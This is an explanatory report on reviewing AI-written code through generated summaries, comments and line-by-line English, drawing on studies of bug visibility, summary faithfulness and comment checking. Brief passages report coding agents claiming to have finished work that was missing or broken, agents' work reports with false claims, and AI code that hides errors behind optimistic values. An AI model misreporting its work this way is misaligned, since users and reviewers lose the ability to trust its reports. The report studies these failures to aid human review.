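# Reviewing AI-written code through generated natural-language documentation: what reviewers catch and what they miss

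## Checking AI-written code by reading a description of it

Reviewing code through generated documentation means checking a program without reading its source code. A tool, usually a language model, describes in plain language what the finished program does, and a person reads the description to decide whether the program does what they wanted. The practice matters more when a language model also wrote the program, because there may be no human who has read the code.

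Suppose the manager of a small online shop types a request to a coding assistant: "Merge duplicate customer records. Then remove inactive customers, meaning those whose last purchase was more than 12 months ago, and keep a backup of the ones you remove." The model writes forty lines of Python, which the manager cannot read. A second run of the model generates a short English description from the code. The manager compares the description with what they had in mind, then approves the program or objects to something in it.

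The manager's request doesn't mention people who opened an account yesterday and haven't bought anything yet, but the manager would not want to lose them. *Intent* here means everything the person wants the program to do, including wishes they never wrote down. A *mismatch* is a point where the program's behaviour differs from that intent. *Generated documentation* is natural-language text produced from the finished code. It is *faithful* if it states nothing false about the code, and *complete* if it includes every behaviour the reader needs to know about to judge the program.

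In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) uses the term "intent gap" for the difference between what a user means and what a program does. Lahiri's example is a request to remove duplicates from a list of numbers. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one reading keeps a single copy of each number and returns 1, 2, 3, 4. Another removes every number that occurs more than once and returns 1, 3, 4. A typical model writes the first program without asking. If the user meant the second, the code runs and looks competent but returns the wrong list. Lahiri argues that AI makes this old problem worse because models produce code faster than people can examine it, and because the code looks plausible enough to hide its errors.

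Lahiri proposes having models turn the user's intent into tests and logical conditions that a machine can check against the code. Someone still has to decide whether those conditions capture the intent, and Lahiri grants that only the user can settle that. The user therefore has to read some version of the conditions, and may misjudge whether it matches what they wanted.

### Text written before the code and text made from it

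Plans, requirements and specifications can look much like generated documentation, and a model may well have written them too, but they describe what someone wanted before the program existed. If the model then departs from the plan, a manager can't find out by rereading the plan. Generated documentation can show the departure, provided the tool really works from the finished code.

*Programming by Chat* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classified 74,998 messages that 899 developers had sent to the coding assistants Cursor and GitHub Copilot. In about 7% of the messages, developers asked for documentation. Much of it was planning, requirements and progress files, mainly for the assistant to work from later. Some of it, such as summaries of existing modules, explained code to people.

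The same messages suggest why a plan alone is seldom enough for checking. Developers asked for something new in only 5.9% of them, and for changes to existing or half-finished code in 24.8%. In another 7.2%, they redirected the assistant after its output ran but didn't do what they wanted. People find out what they want partly by seeing what they got. When these developers tried to understand an existing system, they mostly asked about its behaviour and seldom about what a particular piece of code does, which is the level at which a plain-language description works.

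### Forms of generated documentation

The text can take several forms. The right-hand column shows an invented example of each for the shop's program.

| Form | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | A few sentences about the whole program | "Cleans the customer table by merging duplicates and removing inactive accounts." |
| Inline comment | A note beside a line or block of code | "Drop customers with no recent purchase." |
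| Docstring | A note at the head of a function (a named block of code) on what goes in and what comes out | "Takes the customer table and a cut-off date; returns the customers who bought after that date." |
| Pull request description | The text submitted with a pull request, a proposed code change that others review | "Adds a monthly clean-up of inactive customers, with backup." |
| Rule-based rendering | Each line of code turned into English by fixed rules | "For each customer in customers, if last_purchase is before today minus 365 days, remove customer." |
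| Formal specification put back into English | A condition that a machine can check, restated in words | "When the function has finished, every remaining customer has bought something in the past 365 days." |

When a model freely writes a summary, comment, docstring or pull request description, it also chooses what to mention. The summary in the table omits the cut-off, so no reader could use it to discover that the program has the wrong one. Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*, regard free summaries and comments as lossy for this reason. They instead propose a translator that breaks the program into its grammatical parts and applies a fixed rule to each condition, loop and assignment. It still uses a language model to turn library functions (ready-made routines, often with cryptic names) into readable phrases.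 Because the translation is so thorough, it is also long, with about forty lines of English for forty lines of code.

A formal specification leaves things out in another way. It usually consists of *assertions*, lines of code stating a condition that must hold. An assertion about a function's result is a *postcondition*. A correct program would satisfy the postcondition in the table, but so would a program that deleted every customer. Lahiri describes a real case in which GPT-4 wrote a specification for finding the elements two lists have in common. Expert reviewers labelled it strong, although a program that always returned an empty list would have met it.

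### Why people read the text and leave the code

Many of the people who now ask AI for programs cannot read the code. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that the company's coding agent had more than 5 million weekly users in June 2026. About a fifth were knowledge workers outside software development, and that group was growing more than three times as fast as the developers. Many of them only wanted reports and spreadsheets, but according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), engineering or coding made up over a quarter of what the company's own business staff did with the tool. Zapier's *34% of people shipping software using AI tools have no formal programming* surveyed about 800 US employees who build software with AI and found that more than half of those without a programming background make things that customers or the public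 will see. Zapier sells tools to such people, so its figures should be read with some caution.

These users do appear to get working results. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with its agent Claude Code. People made about 70% of the decisions on what to do and 20% of those on how to do it. In sessions that produced code, people outside software occupations reached a verified success 29% of the time, compared with 34% for people in software occupations. However, a success can count as verified because the user said the result was right, and it is unclear whether users can judge that.

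Training in programming does not always make people confident that they can check AI-written code. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) surveyed students close to graduation, most of whom had already worked in software development. Of these students, 61% believed they could instruct an agent well enough to get the result they wanted, but only 36% believed they could assess whether the code it generated was correct.

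Professional programmers can read the code, but there is too much of it. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) reports that agents started more than 40% of all pull requests on the code-hosting platform GitHub in September 2026, up from 17% in March. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines how such growth affected review at one mid-sized software company, whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output of merged pull requests within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

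Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice the load. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%, and the share approved without a comment stayed at about half.

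He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, allowing for size. Those labelled as AI-written were no less likely to get a human review and took about 20% longer from first review to merging, which is some evidence that reviewers didn't simply approve AI code without scrutiny. The problem seems to have been volume. There was also no visible collapse in quality, since the rate at which developers undid merged changes stayed flat. He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects and that a company with unlimited AI budgets is not typical. Their records also cannot show whether reviewers who approved without commenting had read the code, the description or neither.

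Developers' own accounts are consistent with this. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, without aiming for a representative sample. Of these, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with what agents produce, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code. When reviewing, 63% compared the output with the requirements and 56% looked through the changed lines. And 41% said they often met agents that claimed to have finished while parts were missing or broken, so an agent's own account of its work may be unreliable.

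Many developers still read AI-written code. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) found that experienced developers planned before letting an agent build anything and validated all its output, and about half of Wu and colleagues' respondents said they still carefully reviewed most or all generated code. These developers can use a description to guide their reading, while the shop manager uses it instead of reading the code.

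### Five mismatches in one request

Yuan and colleagues identify seven types of mismatch between what a program does and what it was meant to do. Five are enough to show the range, and all five can occur in the shop manager's program.

| Mismatch | What the program does | What a faithful and complete description would contain |
|---|---|---|
| Missing step | Removes inactive customers without saving a backup | No mention of a backup |
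| Extra step | Also cancels the gift cards of the customers it removes | "Cancel the gift cards of each removed customer." |
| Wrong value | Uses a cut-off of 180 days | "Remove customers whose last purchase was more than 180 days ago." |
| Wrong order | Removes inactive customers first and merges duplicates afterwards | "Remove inactive customers. Then merge duplicate records." |
| Choice the request left open | Counts people who have never bought anything as inactive | "If a customer has no purchase date, remove the customer." |

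The wrong value and the extra step are the easiest to catch because each makes the description look odd. The wrong order is harder to catch because both steps are present and correct, so the manager has to work out what happens when they are swapped. For example, a customer might have two records, one last used three years ago and a new one from last week. Merging first gives one active record with her whole history. Removing first deletes the old record, and the history in it, before the two can be merged.

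People who have never bought anything are an example of *underspecification*, where the request leaves a choice open and the model makes it. Nothing in the program contradicts the manager's request, so rereading the request would not help. The manager may never have thought about these customers until reading about them in the description.

When a program lacks a step, its description has no statement about that step for the reader to question. The manager has to remember the backup and notice that the text never mentions one. Even then, they can conclude that the program makes no backup only if the description is complete, because a loose summary may have left it out.

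### Three conditions for catching a mismatch

A reader can catch a mismatch through generated documentation only if this kind of text can express the mismatch, the particular text states it, and the reader recognises it as wrong. If the mismatch is a missing step, the text must instead be complete enough for the omission to show.

The first condition can fail because of a technical detail. Suppose the library's delete command returns a shortened copy of the customer table and leaves the original unchanged, and the program discards the copy and saves the original. "Delete inactive customers from the table" is a fair description of that line, but the inactive customers stay in the table. Only someone who knows the library would see the fault. Such cases seem to be a minority, since Yuan and colleagues judged about four in five of the bugs they examined to be visible in their kind of documentation.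 The second condition fails when the text is false or omits the point, for instance if it gives the cut-off as 12 months when the code uses 180 days. The third fails when the manager reads "180 days" and accepts it. This is a *false acceptance*, a reviewer's approval of something that is wrong. The *detection rate* is the share of real errors that reviewers report as errors.

Some invented numbers show how the conditions combine. Say that a description could express 80% of mismatches, that the text states 85% of those, and that the reader recognises half of the ones it states. Then

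0.8 × 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.34

and the manager catches about a third. Out of 100 mismatches, 80 are expressible, 68 reach the page and 34 meet with an objection. Each factor is conditional on the one before it: the 0.5 applies only to mismatches that the text does state. The calculation is an aid to reading the cases, not a published model, and it ignores the cost of false alarms, when a reader objects to something that was right.

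It does help to show which improvements would be worthwhile. With these numbers, a perfectly faithful and complete text would raise the total only from 34 to 40, while a reader who recognised three quarters of the stated mismatches would raise it to 51. Improving one factor can also worsen another. If the perfect text were so long that the reader recognised only 40% of what it stated, the total would drop to 32, below the original 34. An experiment that gives people only texts in which the error is plainly stated measures the last factor alone, so a detection rate of 50% there is compatible with catching a third of all mismatches, or fewer.

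## Which bugs a description of the code can show

Yuan and colleagues measured how often a description of the code can reveal a bug. They had two language models, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, write programs for 148 difficult tasks, then turned each program into detailed English with their rule-based translator. Two experienced programmers labelled each bug as recognisable from the English or not.

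The tasks come from BigCodeBench, a widely used set of 1,140 Python exercises, such as plotting sales figures or cleaning up files, that mostly require calls to ready-made library functions. According to *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025), the 148 tasks in BigCodeBench's "hard" subset come with 854 small automatic tests, which determine whether a program counts as correct. Models solve most of the easier tasks, so the hard ones yield more bugs to study. The models studied are slightly dated. Opus 4.7 ranked third in capability among the models tracked by the research group Epoch AI when it came out in April 2026, and the group's *Claude Opus 4.7* now ranks it 30th. Newer models probably make fewer of these bugs, and perhaps a different mix of them.

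| | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs | 191 | 203 |
| Recognisable from the English | 156 (81.7%) | 169 (83.3%) |
| Of the recognisable bugs: a few lines are enough to judge | 134 (85.9%) | 153 (90.5%) |
| Of the recognisable bugs: due to underspecification | 68 (43.6%) | 79 (46.7%) |
| Not recognisable | 35 | 34 |

The two models had nearly the same results, with a little over four in five bugs visible in the text. To see most of those bugs, the programmers needed only the faulty line and a few lines around it. That is encouraging, because forty lines of English are hard to keep in mind at once, but readers still have to find the faulty line themselves.

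### Seven types of bug

Yuan and colleagues sort the bugs into seven types. Five of them occur in the shop manager's program: missing steps, extra steps, wrong values, wrong order and choices that the request left open. For a less obvious set of cases, suppose someone asks for a program that reads a year of orders, works out the average order value in euros for each region, and saves a chart. (The example is invented.)

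An extra step might be the line "Remove every order that has no postcode", which silently drops those orders from the averages. Steps in the wrong sequence are one kind of wrong execution flow, a type that also covers errors in conditions and loops. For example, the program might average the orders before converting foreign currencies, and so add Swedish kronor to euros. The shop's program doesn't show the type called wrong action, such as computing the median when the user asked for the average.

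Underspecification can hide a failure completely. The user never said what should happen if the orders file won't open, and the description contains the line "If the file cannot be opened, return 0 for every region." The program returns zeros instead of reporting an error, so the user gets a chart showing zero for every region and no sign that the file failed to open. *AIRA* (2026), a framework for inspecting AI-written code, describes this as a pattern engineers notice in such code, which suppresses errors and returns optimistic values so that a failure looks like success.

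The seventh type is a lack of domain knowledge, which Yuan and colleagues encountered when they tried their tool on finance programs. When a program tests a trading strategy on past prices, using information that traders did not yet have is a mistake called look-ahead bias. "Buy at today's opening price if today's closing price is higher" accurately describes a program with this bug, but a reader has to ask when the closing price becomes known to notice it.

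### How much underspecification there really is

Underspecification accounts for 147 of the 325 visible bugs, or 45%. A description made from the code can help most with this type, because rereading the request is useless. Generating several programs from an ambiguous request reveals the ambiguity only if the programs differ. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, found that models often implement the same wrong reading every time. This happened more than five times as often when they deliberately put gaps into benchmark requests. A line-by-line description shows which reading the code implements after one attempt, provided the code contains a line for it. If the code doesn't handle a file that fails to open, the description won't mention that case, and the reader has to notice the omission.

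One problem with the 45% is that it depends on the benchmark's definition of what the user wanted. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) includes an audit of all 1,140 BigCodeBench tasks, done to get reliable test questions for research on AI debate. The audit flagged 646 tasks (57%) for at least one flaw and found 552 tasks whose wording allows two or more reasonable readings.

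Task 120 is to generate as many random dates as there are days in a range, counting both the first and the last day. The range from 1 to 10 January should give ten dates, but a program passes the test only if it returns nine. Task 664 is to chart monthly sales for several products, with shading to show the variability. The task doesn't specify whether each product gets its own shaded band or all of them share one, but only programs that draw separate bands pass the tests. A user might be happy with a program that fails either task's tests. The tests for task 258 use data that they never define, so every program fails.

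Language models did most of this auditing, so the exact counts should be treated with some caution, although the audit independently found nine of ten faults that users had already reported. It covers the whole benchmark and gives no separate figure for the 148 hard tasks. In the worst case, all 147 underspecification bugs would reflect disagreements with the benchmark that no real user would care about. Excluding them would lower the share of bugs visible in the English by about ten points, but it would still be 72% (178 of 247).

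Faulty tests can also distort the sample by missing bugs. The audit found 243 tasks whose tests would pass a trivial or dummy program. Yuan and colleagues probably didn't count bugs that no test catches, and it is hard to guess whether those bugs are easier or harder to see in a description.

Evidence from outside the benchmark also suggests that unstated requirements cause many failures. In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, Onagh and Nayebi (2026) gave each of 72 people one of two small Python tasks, such as suggesting free meeting times, to complete with ChatGPT. One group could prompt as they liked. A second group first filled in a short template with the goal, inputs, outputs and constraints. A third had to write down much more, including what must always hold, what the program must never do, edge cases and how to break ties. Out of 33 hidden tests,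 the programs failed an average of 21.5 in the first group, 19.7 in the second and 11.4 in the third. Unsupported assumptions caused failures on 58% of the relevant tests in the first group and 24% in the third.

A little structure hardly helped, but spelling out the awkward cases roughly halved the failures. This difference is clear when the groups are compared directly, but in a model that adjusts for other factors, it is not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The hidden tests also depend partly on which rules the researchers considered plausible, so this experiment shares some of the benchmark's weakness. Even with the long template, only one of 24 programs passed every test. People apparently cannot write down everything in advance, so a text that shows them the choices afterwards could still help.

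### What stays hidden in library calls

The other 69 bugs, about one in six, involved the use of library functions and did not show in the English. Fixed rules can translate a condition or a loop more or less exactly because the program spells it out. A library call contains only the function's name and arguments, and the code that defines what the function does is elsewhere. The description replaces the name with a short phrase, which can be accurate but leave out the detail a reviewer needs to see the bug.

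The choice of function can disappear in this way. Python programmers commonly use two libraries, NumPy and pandas, that both calculate a standard deviation (a measure of how spread out some numbers are). By default NumPy divides by the number of values, *n*, and pandas divides by *n* − 1. For the prices 2, 4 and 6 the squared distances from the average add up to 8, so the results are

NumPy: √(8/3) ≈ 1.63

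pandas: √(8/2) = 2

"Compute the standard deviation of prices" accurately describes code that uses either the sample or the population formula. A statistician might care a great deal which one the program used, but couldn't tell from the description.

Readers can misunderstand an argument even when the description copies it exactly. In pandas, setting the "keep" argument to "False" when dropping duplicates removes every copy of a repeated record, including the first. A reader who sees "Remove duplicates from customers with keep = False" may well think that one record per customer stays. Lahiri's example of removing duplicates from a list involves the same confusion, but here the description includes the choice and the reader may still miss it.

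A harmless-sounding description can hide a bug involving a return value. Python's sort command for lists rearranges the list itself and returns nothing, so code described as "Sort scores, then store the result in ranking" leaves "ranking" without the sorted scores. A description can also omit side effects, which are changes a function makes besides its main job. "Open archive.csv for writing" accurately describes a line that, in Python's ordinary writing mode, erases whatever the file contained.

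These examples are illustrations, but mistakes like them are well documented. In *Identifying and Mitigating API Misuse in Large Language Models* (2025), Zhuo, He and colleagues manually examined 6,701 cases in which models had misused a library. In one type of misuse, the model calls a valid function that is wrong for the task, such as one that returns an absolute value when the program needs the length of a vector. They also point out that misuse can cause subtly wrong behaviour rather than immediate failure. A user who runs the program may therefore not notice the mistake either. The models studied are several generations old, so the frequencies no longer mean much, but the types of mistake still help show what a description can hide.

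A more detailed English description could show most of these bugs. For example, "Remove every customer who appears more than once, including the first record" would reveal the duplicate problem. The 69 bugs were hidden in this translation because it describes library calls in short phrases. A translator that explained every default setting and side effect would reveal more of them, but its text would be much longer.

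### From visible to noticed

The 82% is an upper limit on the share of bugs that people would catch with this kind of description. The two programmers who labelled the bugs had the failing tests and error messages in front of them. They knew that a bug existed and roughly what it was, and had to decide only whether the English showed it. An ordinary reader has to go through a mostly correct text without knowing whether there is anything to find.

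Hindsight helps most with underspecification, because the labellers could see from the failing test which choice was correct under the benchmark. Someone who reads "If the file cannot be opened, return 0 for every region" without that test must realise that this is a choice, imagine the alternative and decide that they would have preferred it. The labellers were also experienced programmers, and a shop manager may not recognise some of the bugs that they could see in a formula or a sequence of steps.

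Debugging researchers ran into a similar problem long before language models. Many tools for finding bugs rank lines of code by how suspicious they are, and their designers judged them by how high the faulty line ranked. This assumes that a programmer who looks at the faulty line will see what is wrong with it, which Parnin and Orso called "perfect bug understanding" in *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?* (2011). They gave 24 graduate students such a tool and two programs that failed in a known way. Ten of the students clicked on the faulty line, but only one stopped using the tool there. The others kept using it for another ten minutes on average.

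Ten people is a small sample, and some may have recognised the fault but kept working on a repair. They were also reading code rather than English. But they knew the program was broken, could reproduce the failure and had a tool pointing to the right line. The reader of a description usually has none of these advantages. So although a few lines were enough to judge nearly nine in ten of the visible bugs, people who read those lines may not flag the bugs.

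Readers may also start out too trusting. Before learning their results, Onagh and Nayebi's participants estimated how well their programs would do on the hidden tests. Those who had written no specification overestimated the pass rate by about 23 percentage points. Those who had written the most detailed one underestimated it by about 22 points, although their programs were better. Writing out what they wanted made people more suspicious without making their estimates more accurate, though Onagh and Nayebi call this an improvement in calibration. For someone deciding whether to approve a program, too much doubt is probably the safer mistake.

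Measuring what people notice requires readers who don't already know the answer. In one such experiment, reported in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) found that explanations did not help the 86 programmers overall. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) tests whether business users can find flaws in analyses that come with accurate explanations.

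The ceiling also applies only to line-by-line documentation, where an unwanted filter or fallback value has to appear somewhere. A short summary of the orders program might be "Calculates the average order value for each region and saves a chart." That summary would also describe a version that drops orders without a postcode, one that mixes kronor with euros, and one that reports zero when the file is missing.

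## Whether generated summaries report what the code does

A freely written summary can omit a bug or present it as correct behaviour. In *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*, Khatib, Pu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens using *mutations*, small deliberate changes to code that alter its behaviour. They checked whether the summary changed when the program did, adapting a technique software testers use to find out whether their tests would catch a fault.

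### Summarising a program before and after a change

The researchers gave a model a program with the instruction "Explain the following code snippet in plain English." They made one change to the program by hand, opened a fresh session so that the model had no record of the earlier version, and gave it the changed program with the same instruction. A person then compared the two summaries. The model passed the test for that altered program, or mutant, if the person could tell from the summaries what had changed.

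The changes to the code were of three kinds. A statement mutation removes, repeats or moves a line. A value mutation changes a constant or a parameter, and a decision mutation changes an arithmetic or logical operator, for example by turning "greater than" into "less than".

One of their examples is a heap, which stores items in a list with the smallest first. The function "get_min" returns the first item, and the mutation makes it return the last. For a heap stored as 1, 3, 2, 7, 5, the original returns 1 and the mutated version returns 5. GPT-4 summarised both versions as returning "the smallest element in the heap".

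People judged the summaries because the usual automatic scores count shared words, and a true summary can share nearly all its words with a false one. Khatib and colleagues also considered rebuilding the code from each summary and testing it, but decided that errors in the rebuilding could hide such small differences.

Their first experiment used 324 mutants, 27 for each of 12 Python programs that GPT-4 had written with some manual editing. Two of the researchers judged every pair of summaries and agreed on 96.6% of them. GPT-4's summaries revealed 76.5% of the changes in single-function programs, 33.3% in programs with one class (a bundle of data and the functions that work on it), 28.4% in programs with several classes, and 17.3% in programs that also ran several threads (tasks that run at the same time).

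Neither the kind of change nor its position in the program had a statistically significant overall effect on whether the summaries revealed it. The programs in which they did reveal it were clearly shorter, with a median of 60 lines compared with 116 for the rest. The more complex programs were also longer, so it is hard to tell whether length or complexity made the summaries miss the change. Length may matter partly because an explanation of a long program has fewer words per line of code.

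### From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2

GPT-4 is now several generations old and its scores are mainly of historical interest, so Khatib and colleagues compared it with GPT-5.2 on 50 programs from the Less Basic Python Problems collection. People with competitive programming experience wrote these problems and solutions from scratch or from non-public sources, so that models would be unlikely to have seen them in training. Each program received one mutation of each kind.

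| Kind of change | Revealed by GPT-4's summaries | Revealed by GPT-5.2's summaries | Missed by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | 46.0% | 76.0% | 12 of 50 |
| Decision | 44.0% | 88.0% | 6 of 50 |
| Value | 58.0% | 92.0% | 4 of 50 |
| All | 49.3% | 85.3% | 22 of 150 |

This is a large improvement, measured on the same programs, changes and instructions. One researcher judged all of these summaries, but any bias would probably have affected both models similarly. With only 150 mutants, GPT-5.2's true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 79% and 90%.

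More than half of the mutations GPT-5.2 missed were statement mutations, which resemble the missing step and the wrong order in the shop manager's program. The model is therefore most reliable on wrong values and weakest on mismatches that readers also find hard to catch.

The introductory calculation assumed that 85% of the mismatches that could appear in the text do appear. GPT-5.2's result happens to match that figure, but nearly all the programs it was tested on were single functions, where GPT-4 also did best. Khatib and colleagues expect GPT-5.2 to do worse on larger programs, though not as badly as GPT-4, but they leave the question open. Programs that people request from coding agents today can easily span several files.

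### Leaving the change out, or describing the program that should have been

The summaries failed in two ways. First, some were too abstract to mention the logic that had changed. One test program has a function, "find", that follows links from an item to the root of its group and returns that root. The mutation removed the returned value, so the function reached the root but returned nothing. GPT-4's summaries of both versions explained that the function finds the root but omitted what it returns. What the summaries included was acceptable, but a reader could not have learned from them that the program was broken.

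In other cases the summary covered the changed logic but described it as it had been before the change. Merge sort sorts a list by splitting it, sorting the parts and merging them. Khatib and colleagues deleted a line that advances a counter during the merging, but GPT-4 still wrote that the program advances the counter. In another program they changed the formula for how full a table is from size divided by capacity to size multiplied by capacity, and GPT-4 still described a division. It had apparently recognised a familiar algorithm and filled in the usual details without checking them against the code.

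This report calls the abstract summary incomplete and the other kind unfaithful. The unfaithful kind is probably more dangerous for a reviewer. A careful reader can notice that a summary doesn't mention the returned value and ask about it, but a reader who is told that the program divides size by capacity has no reason to ask, because a correct program would do that. The false statements tend to describe what a sensible person would have wanted the program to do, which is also what the reader hopes to find, so they are less likely to seem odd than random errors would be.

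### Names and text inside the code

Some of the misleading information comes from the program itself. One program in the mutation study lists a shop's customers with the money in their wallets. The mutation made it print the contents of their shopping carts instead, but left the label "Wallet: " in front of each entry. GPT-4 reported that the program prints wallet balances. The label had no effect on what the program printed after it, but the model seems to have relied on the label more than on the code.

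Names can have the same effect. Renaming a function or variable throughout a program doesn't change what the program does, so a summary based on the program's behaviour should still be correct afterwards. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, replaced the names in short functions with names from unrelated functions. They then showed models the code with two descriptions, one of the code and one of the function that had supplied the names, and asked which was right. GPT-4o-mini chose correctly 99% of the time with the original names and 76% of the time with the borrowed ones. Its accuracy stayed at 99% with meaningless placeholders such as "var0", so the drop came from misleading names rather than from the loss of informative ones.

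Among single-name replacements, changing the function's own name harmed the summaries most. Warning the models that names might be unreliable, or showing them examples, only partly reduced the effect. The models are old and the names were deliberately absurd, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about ordinary code today. In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) found a similar pattern when they asked small reasoning models to predict a program's output. The best model was right 64% of the time with either the original or meaningless names, and 52% of the time with misleading ones.

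Misleading names may be a particular problem in AI-written code, because a model that misinterprets a request will often still name things after it. Suppose the shop's program has a function called "remove_inactive_12_months" that uses 180 days. If a second model summarises the function using the name rather than the number, the manager reads back their own request and approves the program. No one appears to have tested this example, and a current model may well report the 180 days, but it illustrates how the wording of a request can end up in a summary that is supposed to check the code.

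In the GPT-5.2 comparison, the programs' names had little chance to mislead. Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, removed meaningful names from two kinds of code and had GPT-4o score the resulting summaries out of 100. For classes with descriptive names, such as a Minesweeper game, the scores of GPT-4o's own summaries fell from 87.3 to 58.7. For solutions to competitive-programming problems, they fell only from 73.4 to 70.1. Such solutions often have one-letter names anyway, and the algorithm shows what they are for. Business software is usually more like the Minesweeper game, because its names convey most of its purpose.

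Without the names, the models often described a class line by line instead of explaining its purpose. This lowered their scores, which depend partly on whether a summary shows an understanding of purpose. For someone checking a program, though, a line-by-line description could be more useful than an explanation of what the program is for.

### What a reader with one summary would notice

The judges in the mutation study compared the summary of the altered program with a summary of the correct one, which a reviewer doesn't have. In one merge sort mutant, the program splits a list only if it has more than two items, when it should split any list with more than one. GPT-4 reported the new condition accurately. The change from 1 to 2 is easy to spot beside the original summary, but a reader who sees only "greater than 2" has to realise that a list of two items will never be sorted. The study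 rightly counts the summary as a success, but many reviewers who read it would miss the bug.

GPT-5.2 sometimes removes this difficulty by calling the change a mistake. More than 48% of its summaries that revealed the mutation included wording such as "bug", "incorrect" or "will crash". A reader with a single summary would therefore have received an explicit warning for roughly 40% of the 150 mutants, and for another 45% would have had to spot the problem in a plain statement of what the code does. The warnings are less useful if the model also often calls correct code a bug, which this score does not measure.

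The warnings are probably less common for the mistakes that matter to the shop manager. A mutation in a well-known algorithm contradicts something the model has seen many times, but no textbook gives the right cut-off for an inactive customer, and removing people who have never bought anything is a sensible thing for a program to do. Underspecification was common among the bugs that Yuan and colleagues studied, and in such cases a model that sees only the code has little basis for a warning. At most, it can state the choice clearly enough for the user to notice. Khatib and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't design their mutations to imitate typical bugs, and suggest repeating the test with changes from real bug fixes.

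Some features of the study may instead make summaries look worse than they need to be. The study used a single plain instruction, like one a developer with no special skill in prompting would write. An instruction to report every condition, constant and returned value would probably reveal more changes but produce a longer text. The score also counts every omission as a failure, even those a particular reader wouldn't care about.

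### False statements in generated comments

A mutation tests only whether the summary is right about one known detail, so errors elsewhere in the summary don't affect the score. In *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution*, Kang, Milliken and Yoo (2024) examined entire comments. They had three models each write comments for the same 180 functions from established Java projects, 540 comments in total. One researcher then compared every comment with the code, the functions it called and the developers' own comment. About half of the comments by the open model StarCoder contained at least one false statement, as did a third of those by GPT-3.5 and a fifth of those by GPT-4.

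The functions were those with the longest human-written comments, so they may have been harder to describe than most. Kang and colleagues sorted GPT-3.5's errors into four types:

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong intent | The comment allows any compression method on a list, but the developers support only some of them |
| Reference to something that doesn't exist | The comment mentions a function "addOption", which the relevant classes don't have |
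| Wrong guess about code elsewhere | The comment promises that a returned object contains certain locations in a file, but the object has no such data |
| Wrong account of the code itself | The comment warns of an error for inputs of zero or less, but the code quietly returns "not a number" |

The last two types were the most common. The model guesses wrong about code elsewhere because it is given one function and has to infer what the functions that function calls will do. Giving it more code could help, but in the last type, the model misdescribed lines it had been given.

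More recent studies have counted errors in text other than code summaries. Nguyen Tung, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair*, judged 69% of 1,756 explanations of bug repairs incorrect. However, the explanations came from GPT-4o and the even older CodeLlama, and explaining why a program fails is harder than describing what it does. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 reports agents wrote about their own work. Those reports also cover which commands the agent ran and whether the tests passed, so the figure isn't an error rate for code summaries.

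### Checking a comment by running tests made from it

Kang and colleagues first tried nine existing methods of spotting inaccurate comments, including asking GPT-3.5 whether the comment matched the code. None produced scores with a statistically significant relationship to accuracy. They then tried an indirect check called document testing. A model lists the claims in the comment that a program could check, in the form "when this happens, the function does that". It writes three small tests for each claim, and the computer runs them on the code. The researchers give the model the function's name and inputs but not its inner workings, because it might otherwise write tests that fit the code and ignore the comment.

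In one successful case, a comment stated that a function for looking up a value in a table would return nothing if the column didn't exist. The resulting test looked up a column called "UnknownCol", and the function stopped with an error instead. A developer could see which sentence was false and what the code did. The same check would probably expose the false summary of "get_min", because a test that fills a heap with several numbers and checks that the function returns the smallest would fail on the altered code.

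A single failed test doesn't prove that the comment is wrong, since the model may have written a bad test. The method only assumes that tests made from accurate comments pass more often. Let *p* be the chance that a test passes if the comment is accurate, and *q* the chance if it is inaccurate. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the comment is accurate after some tests are

odds before the tests × (*p*/*q*)^passes × ((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))^failures

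Suppose *p* is 0.8, *q* is 0.6, and two in three comments are accurate (all invented numbers), so the odds that a comment is accurate start at 2 to 1. Each pass multiplies the odds by 1.33, and each failure halves them. After three passes and two failures, the odds are about 1.19 to 1, so the chance that the comment is accurate has dropped from 67% to 54%.

Taking logarithms turns this into a simple score, the number of passes minus a weight times the number of failures. The score worked best when one failure counted for more than ten passes. Weighting failures heavily makes sense because a comment with nine true statements and one false one still counts as inaccurate, even though most of its tests pass.

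The check helped but was far from reliable. Kang and colleagues tested it on 141 comments written by GPT-3.5. The results here exclude errors about intent or missing references, which can't be checked by running the code. At the best setting, a random accurate comment scored higher than a random inaccurate one 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Rejecting every comment below a certain score removed 46% of the inaccurate comments and kept 72% of the accurate ones. If a third of the comments were inaccurate before filtering, about 27% of the remaining ones would be inaccurate.
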